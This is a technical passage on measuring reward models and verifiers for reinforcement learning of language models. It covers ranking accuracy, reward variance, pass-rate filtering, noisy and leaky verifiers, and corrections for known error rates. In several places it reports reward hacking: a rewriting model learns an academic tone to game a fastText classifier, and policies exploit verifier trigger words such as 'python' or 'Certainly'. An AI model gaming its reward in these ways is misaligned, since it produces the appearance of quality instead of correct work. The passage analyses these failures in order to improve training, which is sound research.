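| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% | 64% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 70% | 65% | 57% | 49% | 63% | 61% |
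| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67% | 73% | 55% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| Rule: longer answer wins | 48% | 50% | 48% | 31% | 52% | 46% |

On coding, Nemotron did about as well as chance, and InternLM2-7B gave the higher score to the wrong program more often than to the correct one. Their ROC areas were 0.51 and 0.46. A policy trained on InternLM2-7B's scores for these programs would, on average, learn from more pairs ranked in the wrong order than in the right order.

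The bottom row suggests one possible cause, which is that reward models had learned to favour long answers. The longer program was correct in only 31% of pairs, so such a model would do badly on them. A rule that picked the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time, which is better than every reward model and judge in Frick and colleagues' full table except OffsetBias. The researchers did not test this explanation. All of these graders date from 2024 and newer ones do better overall, so the table is better evidence of how much accuracy can vary between subjects than of how good graders are now.

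### Why an average can mislead

The averages in the right-hand column of that table are little help to a trainer who wants a model to write correct code. The average scores of OffsetBias and InternLM2-7B differ by four points, but their coding scores differ by thirty. QRM-Gemma-2-27B has a higher average on RewardBench 2 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but scores 17 points lower on precise instructions. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of RewardBench 2, recommends choosing by the dimensions that matter to the user instead of one overall score.

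Even within a single domain, an average score can hide which grader is better for a particular task. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters, on pairs of translations that human raters had scored almost equally. From English into Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese into English, it did so 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also argues that many rewards encode one organisation's policies, such as what a chatbot should refuse, and doubts that general benchmarks are useful for comparing them.

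General scores are somewhat informative. Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on five sets of tests, including both versions of RewardBench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The correlations between the scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. However, some of the 17 were made deliberately bad by training them on reversed preferences, which makes high correlations easier to get. So a very low average is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high average doesn't show that the model can grade a particular skill.

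Researchers have started to build narrower benchmarks. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests graders of long research reports. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether graders can pick the answer that suits a particular user, and none scored above 76% in any of its three domains. Larger models weren't reliably better. For example, InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored lower than its seven-billion-parameter one in all three domains. These results are more recent than those for coding, but they concern personal taste, so they don't measure how well a reward recognises a correct bug fix.

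### Building a test set for one capability

A trainer can measure ranking accuracy on the target capability directly, and a few hundred prompts are often enough. The prompts should be a random sample of the training tasks. The policy answers each one perhaps 16 times, with the same settings as in training, and the reference standard labels the answers. The answers should come from the policy itself because a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. In Frick and colleagues' data, Nemotron had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.66 on answers by Llama 3 8B and 0.56 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku.

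For each prompt with both correct and wrong answers, the trainer draws one of each at random and scores both with the reward. A tie counts as half a correct ranking. If a judge compares the answers side by side, the trainer should randomize their order. The result doesn't apply to prompts with only correct or only wrong answers, so the trainer should record how many there were.

The result is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of pairs. If the measured accuracy is $\hat p$ on $n$ independent pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

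$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This method gives an interval that contains the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. With 75 correct rankings out of 100, the interval runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. With 400 pairs and the same accuracy, it is half as wide, from 70.8% to 79.2%. A reward that scores 55% on 100 pairs could be no better than chance, because its interval of 45% to 65% includes 50%. Applied to a public benchmark, the formula gives Skywork-Reward-V2's score of 66.3% on 160 precise-instruction prompts a margin of error of about seven points.

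Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent, because a reward that scores one of them wrongly will tend to score the others wrongly too. If a trainer takes ten pairs from each of 100 prompts and treats them as 1,000 independent pairs, the formula gives a margin of ±2.7 points at 75% accuracy. If the pairs from each prompt were always all right or all wrong, the true margin would be ±8.5 points. A safe method is to calculate the accuracy for each prompt, divide the standard deviation of those accuracies by the square root of the number of prompts, and multiply by 1.96 to get the margin.

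To compare two rewards, the trainer should run both on the same pairs. Suppose reward A ranks 156 of 200 pairs correctly and reward B ranks 142, a difference of seven points. If they had used separate sets of pairs, the margin would be ±8.5 points and the difference could be luck. But suppose they used the same pairs, and A alone was right on 24 and B alone on 10. Only those 34 pairs distinguish the two rewards, and the margin shrinks to

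$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{24+10-(24-10)^2/200}}{200} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

so A is probably better.

A trainer who rewrites a rubric until it scores well on these pairs can no longer use them to estimate its accuracy. *Beyond Rubrics* therefore set aside 100 cases from each of five RewardBench 2 domains for improving its judges' instructions and tested on the rest. Public benchmarks carry the same risk on a larger scale. Leading reward models on the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the second version. Much of that drop comes from harder questions and a lower chance baseline. But Malik and colleagues also found that the two sets of scores agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which they take as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the first version.

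## Does the reward separate the answers the model gives now?

Ranking accuracy excludes prompts where the policy's answers are all correct or all wrong. On those prompts, even a flawless verifier gives the model nothing to learn from. So a trainer also needs to know how often the reward gives the policy's current answers different scores, and how far apart those scores are.

### Pass rates and mixed groups

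Suppose the policy passes the tests for a prompt with probability $p$, its pass rate, and each of the $G$ rollouts is an independent attempt. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Any other outcome is a mixed group, with at least one pass and one failure, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ doesn't change the result, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time.

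| Pass rate | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 64 rollouts | Variance of a verdict | Most information per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 0.09 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 0.0099 | 0.08 bits |

The average reward over a batch can hide how few groups are mixed, meaning that they contain both passing and failing answers. Suppose a trainer generates a group of eight answers for each of 100 prompts. If the model has a 50% pass rate on every prompt, about 99 groups will be mixed. If it has a pass rate of 99% on half of the prompts and 1% on the other half, the average reward is still 50%, but only about eight groups will be mixed. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but they require more answers per mixed group. At a pass rate of 1%, the trainer has to generate an average of about 104 answers per mixed group with groups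 of eight, and about 135 with groups of 64.

The fourth column shows the variance of a single pass/fail verdict, $p(1-p)$, which is highest at a pass rate of 0.5. RLOO's average squared advantage is this variance times $G/(G-1)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so every mixed group has an average squared advantage of exactly 1. For example, a single pass among eight rollouts gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. GRPO's average over all groups therefore equals the chance of a mixed group. With groups of eight, lowering the pass rate from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the average squared advantage by a factor of 25 in RLOO and 13 in GRPO.

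The last column gives the entropy of the verdict, an upper limit on the information it can carry:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model almost always fails a prompt, the trainer learns almost nothing from another failure. Eight pass/fail verdicts can carry up to 8 bits at a pass rate of 0.5, but only up to 0.65 bits at 0.01. Even 8 bits is tiny compared with the length of the programs being judged. Verdicts can also carry far less than these limits, since a verdict decided by a coin toss has an entropy of one bit but carries no information about the program.

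Partial credit, such as the share of tests passed, can give programs different rewards even when every program in the group fails, but it can also leave a model stuck on mediocre answers.

### Scores that rank correctly but barely differ

Reward models and many judges give graded scores, so exact ties are less common, but the scores may be very close together. Reward variance measures how widely they spread over the answers that the policy is likely to give to one prompt:

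$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on prompt $x$. The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn at random. Unlike ranking accuracy, reward variance depends only on the size of the gap.

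A reward that gives 0.51 to the three correct median programs and 0.50 to the five wrong ones ranks all fifteen pairs correctly, but its variance is 0.000023, compared with 0.23 for the reward that gives 1 and 0. RLOO would give each correct program an advantage of only +0.007, for a total of 0.021. The five-list test suite ranks only eight of the fifteen pairs correctly, but its advantages for the correct programs total 1.0, about 47 times as much. The flawed suite would therefore push the policy harder towards correct programs, but also towards the faulty program D.

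Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training. Suppose a trainer wants the average reward on some prompt to rise by a given amount. The training time $t$ that this takes satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the quantity in large brackets is the average reward variance over the training prompts before training starts. If it is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the proxy is. The factor $C$ depends on the desired improvement, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

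The proof starts from the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters. The gradient combines a push towards or away from each possible answer, weighted by the answer's probability and by how far its score lies from the average. If all the likely answers score close to the average, the gradient is almost zero. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training begins, but Razin and colleagues showed that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which limits how fast the gradient can grow. The parameters therefore stay close to their starting values for a long time, so the model's answers and the average of any score computed from them hardly change.

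The theorem gives a minimum time, so high variance allows fast improvement but doesn't guarantee it. The minimum is also too loose to predict how long a real run will take, partly because $C$ shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few sampled answers.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

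A reward can rank every answer correctly and still have a variance as close to zero as you like. Razin and colleagues used this, again in a simplified setting, to construct a perfectly accurate reward under which true performance takes arbitrarily long to improve. They also constructed a very inaccurate reward that improves true performance quickly if the starting policy already gives one excellent answer fairly often. This reward gives that answer the top score and all other answers low scores in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

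That second reward is an artificial case, since a trainer who knew the excellent answer wouldn't need a reward to find it. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards train a model quickly and others slowly. Accuracy matters more when a reward is used only to pick the best of several finished answers, because then only the order of the scores counts. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for that purpose.

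The proof that different models need different rewards uses the same idea. It has two reward models, which each give 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. One family of policies often gives the first answer and almost never the second, and the other family does the reverse. For example, one judge might reward only programs that compute a median by calling a library function, and another only those that sort the list themselves. A policy that always calls the library would get the same low score from the second judge on every rollout, even if all its programs were correct.

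### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers by various models, and ArmoRM's scores stood in for true performance. The researchers trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked. Pythia generated the pairs for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model, and the remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback. The sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. It still ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but it barely separated the answers to those prompts.

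To make the variances comparable, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts and divided each reward's scores by their standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. This makes the total variance 1, so the reward variance is roughly the share of the variation that lies between answers to the same prompt. The rest lies between prompts and doesn't affect the advantages.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
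|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Pythia was then trained on each reward with RLOO, using two answers per prompt. With two answers, each advantage is the difference between their scores, so dividing the scores by 1,000 also divides the advantages by 1,000. The shrunk reward raised true performance much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Early in training, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM, although ArmoRM's scores defined success. About three quarters of the variation in ArmoRM's scores is between prompts, which leaves only about a quarter to separate answers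 to the same prompt.

The researchers correlated each property of the rewards with the gain in true reward after one epoch, which in their software was half a pass through the prompts. The correlation was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

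These correlations appear to be based on only six rewards, because the rank correlations in the same table are possible with six items but not with seven. With six independent points, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.83, and about 0.54 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.94. The data therefore aren't enough to show that the combined measure is better than variance alone. For accuracy on Pythia's answers, the interval is −0.89 to 0.69, so even a fairly strong positive relationship is possible.

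A comparison of the five trained reward models also can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy on the policy's own answers, because the models rank in the same order on both. The negative correlation for accuracy depends on the shrunk reward, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. They acknowledge that the relationship could differ with other reward models, though they found similar results with a smaller Pythia model and with a different reward model as the standard. The table also supports testing on the policy's own answers, since the trained reward model with the lowest accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers had the highest accuracy of the five on Pythia's, as well as the highest variance.

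### When high variance doesn't help

Higher reward variance speeds up training towards the answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in true reward, because its rankings were inaccurate. It also had the lowest RewardBench score of the four. The most accurate reward model wasn't always the best either, so a trainer has to check both variance and accuracy.

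The advantage of a less accurate, high-variance proxy also fades with longer training, so it suits a short run better than a long one. In the Pythia runs, training with a proxy could outperform training with ArmoRM for the first couple of epochs, but after that the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Training with accurate rewards also usually reached a given level of true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

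Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but it doesn't make good and bad answers easier to tell apart. It also amplifies the random error in gradients estimated from a few answers. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change the pattern. They suggest training reward models to leave wider gaps between better and worse answers, but did not test this.

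The training method also matters, because GRPO's rescaling would undo almost all of the shrinking in the sixth reward. With two answers per prompt, the higher-scoring one gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between their scores. Razin and colleagues' GRPO runs compared the public reward models and did not include the shrunk reward, so they don't show that it would be slow under GRPO. The clearer dangers for a GRPO user are exact ties and tiny differences that are only noise, which the rescaling also enlarges.

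A trainer can measure all this before training by scoring ten answers to each of 500 prompts, as the researchers did. The 5,000 scores show how many groups are tied and how much of the variation lies between answers to the same prompt. If the answers have labels from the reference standard, the trainer can calculate the ranking accuracy too.

### Choosing prompts by pass rate

When a pass/fail reward gives too few mixed groups, the trainer can change the prompts instead of the reward. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) does this during GRPO training on mathematics problems. The method samples 16 answers to each problem and keeps the problem only if the share of correct answers falls between two limits, such as 20% and 80%. Once 16 problems have qualified, the model trains on them. This keeps the batch size constant,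 whereas deleting unsuitable problems without replacing them would make it vary, which can make training unstable.

The researchers tested models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. Filtering with limits placed evenly around 50% raised the average score over ordinary GRPO by 4.2 points for the smaller model and 4.5 for the larger one. It also overtook ordinary GRPO in less than half as many training updates. The largest gains on single benchmarks are less reliable. The smaller model gained 10 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but each problem counts for about 3.3 points, so the gain amounts to roughly three problems.

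Selecting the problems once, before training, worked less well. When Bae and colleagues selected them using the 3-billion-parameter model's own starting pass rates, the trained model averaged 26.3, the same as with no selection. Using a stronger model's pass rates gave 28.4. One likely reason for the weaker results is that pass rates change as the model learns, so a problem that was useful at the start may produce only passes later.

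Bae and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for pass rates near 50%. They compare the starting policy with the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective, and state that the divergence between the two is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. This minimum is largest at $p = 0.5$. However, the inequality is only an approximation that works when $\beta$ is large. Their exact expression for the divergence is

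$$\ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At a pass rate of $p = 0.9$ with $\beta = 1$, the divergence is 0.035, below the supposed minimum of 0.045. With $\beta = 0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, it is 20.2 at a pass rate of 0.1 and only 11.8 at 0.5. The divergence also describes how much the policy could change, not how quickly it will learn. The formula for mixed groups and the training results are better reasons to prefer prompts of middling difficulty.

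Filtering wastes 16 answers on every rejected problem, because the model must answer a problem before the trainer knows whether to keep it. A sample of 16 also gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A problem with a true pass rate of 10% has about a 7% chance of getting four or more correct answers and being kept despite the 20% limit. If no answers pass, the problem may be too hard for now, or its tests may reject correct answers. Dropping the problem avoids wasted updates in both cases, but a trainer who wants the model to learn hard tasks has to try it again later. The method of Bae and colleagues allows for this by returning to the problems it has tried least often.

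### Three rewards for rewriting web pages

Outside mathematics and code, there may be no pass rate to filter by, and the reward may stop separating answers as training proceeds. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite poor web pages into better training text for other models. They used GRPO with eight rewrites per page and compared three ways of scoring quality, with Qwen3-4B as the rewriter.

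One reward was the score from fastText, a classifier based on short sequences of words. It rose quickly and stayed high because the model had learned to write in an academic tone, which the classifier scores highly. The model had therefore gamed the reward as well as saturated it. Once nearly every rewrite scores close to the maximum, the reward barely separates them.

Another score, data influence, estimated how much each rewritten page would help a partly trained model on a set of reference tasks. This is closer to what the researchers wanted, but the reward stayed low and fell to zero at the end of training, when the model stopped changing the pages. Yu and Xiong suggest that the signal was probably too fine-grained to optimise. They report training curves but not the variance within groups, so the cause remains uncertain. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so small differences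 alone shouldn't have stopped the model from learning. More likely, no style of rewriting raised the score consistently, which fits their remark that the model struggled to find one.

The third score came from DataMan, a language-model judge that rates text on 13 criteria and gives an overall mark of up to 5. The reward was the rewrite's mark minus the original page's mark, combined with checks that the rewrite kept the meaning, structure and approximate length. Yu and Xiong left out pages that already had a 5, because no rewrite could get a higher mark. This reward rose steadily, and the share of pages with the top mark went from 20% to 60%.

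DataMan was nevertheless much worse than fastText at choosing good pages from the existing web. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 28.6 on 22 tasks when trained on pages chosen by fastText, 25.6 with DataMan's choices and 25.0 with random pages. A trainer who compared the two graders only on existing pages would have picked fastText, which the rewriting model learned to game.

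## What do wrong rewards do to training?

A reward can clearly separate the policy's answers and still score some of them wrongly. The harm depends less on the number of errors than on which answers they affect and whether they repeat. Pass/fail verifiers are the simplest case, because their errors can be described by two numbers, the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

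A right answer earns a reward of 1 whenever the verifier passes it, so its expected reward is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of right answers that pass. A wrong answer's expected reward is the false positive rate (FPR). The difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. The five-list test suite for the median function has a $J$ of 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47.

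A verifier that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7. If the policy solves a prompt 30% of the time, 27% of its answers are right and pass, and 14% are wrong and pass, so 66% of the passing answers are right. If it solves the prompt only 2% of the time, 1.8% of its answers are right and pass, and 19.6% are wrong and pass, so only 8% of the passing answers are right.

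Training can still work at a 2% success rate, because a right answer passes 4.5 times as often as a wrong one. In RLOO, a right answer's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by $J$ at either success rate. But about 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and in 83% of those groups the verifier passes some wrong answers and fails others. A perfect verifier would give all eight answers the same score and leave the policy unchanged, but this one makes some wrong answers more likely. These mistaken updates cancel out over many groups if the verifier's errors are random, but add up if it passes the same wrong answer every time.

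### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used $J$ to model a whole training run. They group the policy's possible answers to a prompt into reasoning modes, which are recurring ways of solving it, such as sorting the list or calling a library function. Each mode is either right or wrong. Let $p$ be the total probability of the wrong modes. With one mode of each kind, large groups and small steps, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

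$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q$ is the share of all answers that pass. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ stays above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear and noise only delays this. If $J$ is zero, the policy doesn't move in either direction on average, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate".

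In the model, when several correct modes compete, the one that starts out most likely crowds out the rest, even with a perfect verifier. Adding a KL penalty weakens the main claim. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that point depends on $J$, so a noisier verifier lowers the final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. They treated a test suite's verdicts as true and flipped them at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

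| FPR | FNR | $J$ | Final accuracy | Gain, relative to perfect verifier | Predicted initial speed, relative to perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% | 61% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% | 33% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | −158% | −8% |

The last column adapts the formula to groups of eight. The expected GRPO advantage of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by $J \cdot \mathbb{E}[s]/(q(1-q))$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. The column assumes a success rate of 12.8% on every prompt, although real prompts vary in difficulty.

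Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive $J$, barely moved at zero and collapsed at −0.1. The collapse was much faster than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers that hit the length limit and score zero, which would lower $J$ further. The runs with noisy verifiers ended with lower accuracy than the run with a perfect one, but training stopped too early to show whether they would have caught up. The experiment therefore supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the final outcome.

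Of the two verifiers with a $J$ of 0.3, the one that made only false negatives finished 1.4 points ahead, or about eight problems. Rad and colleagues connect this gap to their result for late training, but that result predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. Conditions at the start of training are a better explanation. At a success rate of 12.8%, the verifier with no false positives passes about 4% of answers, so each pass gets a large advantage. The verifier with many false positives passes 74% of answers, so each pass gets a small one. The same calculation gives the opposite result for a prompt that the model solves 87% of the time. False positives are therefore more harmful than false negatives on hard prompts, but not on easy ones.

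### When the same errors repeat

Real verifiers rarely make random errors. For example, a checker that doesn't recognise 1/2 as equal to 0.5 will reject that answer every time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, concludes that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It defines an error as random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on some other property, such as the format. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the triggering property often enough for training to reinforce it.

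Many models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Some Qwen models have even improved when trained on purely random rewards. This seems to contradict the prediction for a $J$ of zero, and researchers disagree about the cause.

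Exploitable errors can do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier. With a verifier that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When the verifier instead rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger word that earned the reward only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

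Systematic errors also let $J$ change as the policy changes. Suppose the policy trains on the five-list suite and starts with equal probabilities for the eight median programs. Training removes E to H because they fail, and C because it is too slow, though correct. Only A, B and the incorrect D remain, and all three always pass. Accuracy has risen from 37.5% to 67%, but $J$ has fallen from 0.47 to zero, so learning stops. "Rate, not fate" requires $J$ to stay positive throughout training, which a measurement at the start can't establish.

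Averaging $J$ over prompts can also be misleading. A verifier that is perfect on 85% of prompts and always wrong on the other 15% has an average $J$ of 0.7, the same as the verifier with error rates of 20% and 10%. But with the first verifier, the policy learns to give wrong answers on 15% of the prompts.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how often checker errors occur together. Qwen2.5-1.5B generated eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems, and rule-based checkers compared them with the answer key. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Eight errors with that correlation carry only as much information as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) = 1.7$ independent ones, so averaging over the group removes much less noise than it would if the errors were independent. The correlation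 was about zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A likely reason for the correlation is that answers to the same problem tend to use the same notation, and so trigger the same weakness in the checker.

The figure of 0.53 may exaggerate the problem. Xin pooled easy and hard problems, and a checker that makes more mistakes on hard ones would produce a correlation even if its errors on each problem were independent. Repeated errors also don't always push the policy in the wrong direction. If a checker rejects eight right answers, the group is tied and the policy learns nothing from it. Switching between four rule-based checkers reversed the sign of an advantage in at most 0.83% of groups, but the four agree on most answers, and comparing them can't reveal mistakes they share.

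### Training on a leaky test suite

Most experiments inject artificial errors, but in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the errors of an existing test suite and specified the main analysis before collecting the data. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each, which MBPP+ extends with about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in one condition and only the extra tests in the other. Zhang ran each condition five times and used the extra tests to score the trained models on 292 new tasks.

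The original, leaky tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the resulting models did almost as well on the new tasks. They scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. This met the criterion set in advance, which was to rule out a loss of 1.5 points or more. Models from two other families also met it. But the original Qwen model improved by only two or three points in either condition, so within that interval the leaky tests could still have removed about a third of the possible improvement.

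In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantages went to programs that were probably wrong. Yet the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the reward was selecting from mistakes the model already made, and finds no sign that the model had learned to exploit the tests. A larger model or a longer run might behave differently.

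A program can fail the extra tests without being wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 passes in the Qwen runs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were faulty code. The rest failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits, or extra tests that rejected correct code. The true false positive rate was therefore well below what the disagreement between the two test suites suggests.

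A trainer can find the leaks before training with little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of undeserved passes during training. On the 77 tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The check predicts which tasks will produce undeserved rewards, but not how much those rewards will harm the model. On new tasks with the same kind of leak, the models trained on the original tests finished 1.6 points behind, but this analysis was not planned and the other two model families didn't clearly show the gap.

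### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the two error rates, a simple formula removes the bias from the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

If a verifier passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, counting a pass as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29 corrects for these errors on average. A right answer then scores 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 on average, and a wrong one scores 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

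The formula doesn't identify which passes are undeserved. It shifts and stretches all the scores in the same way, so GRPO's advantages don't change. Cai and colleagues therefore use advantages that equal RLOO's up to a fixed scaling factor, and the correction multiplies them by $1/J$, or 1.43 in the example. The multiplier compensates for the slower learning, but it also amplifies random error, especially when $J$ is small.

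The second method needs only the false negative rate. A passing answer gets a weight equal to that rate and a failing one gets the rate minus 1, so with a rate of 10% the weights are +0.1 and −0.9. On average, these weights move the policy in the same direction as the true reward would. To estimate the rate, a small language model rechecks a random sample of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. Suppose the checker passes 400 of 1,000 answers, and the small model accepts 5 of 60 sampled rejections. This suggests that the checker wrongly rejected 50 of the 450 correct answers, a false negative rate of 11%. The estimate assumes that the small model is right and that the checker never passes a wrong answer.

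The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker, with rejections rechecked | Rechecking used for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
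| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Using the second verifier's verdicts directly as rewards worked less well. Rechecking rejections helped only one of the four models, and the language-model judge alone gave worse results than the rule-based checker for all four.

Knowing the error rate may not explain the whole improvement. The second method doesn't subtract the group average, so even tied groups change the policy. In a test with a true false negative rate of 20%, Cai and colleagues gave the method estimates from 10% to 30%, and accuracy changed little. This tolerance makes the method easy to use, but it also suggests that the different advantage formula contributes to the gain. Running the method with the same formula but no error estimate would settle this.

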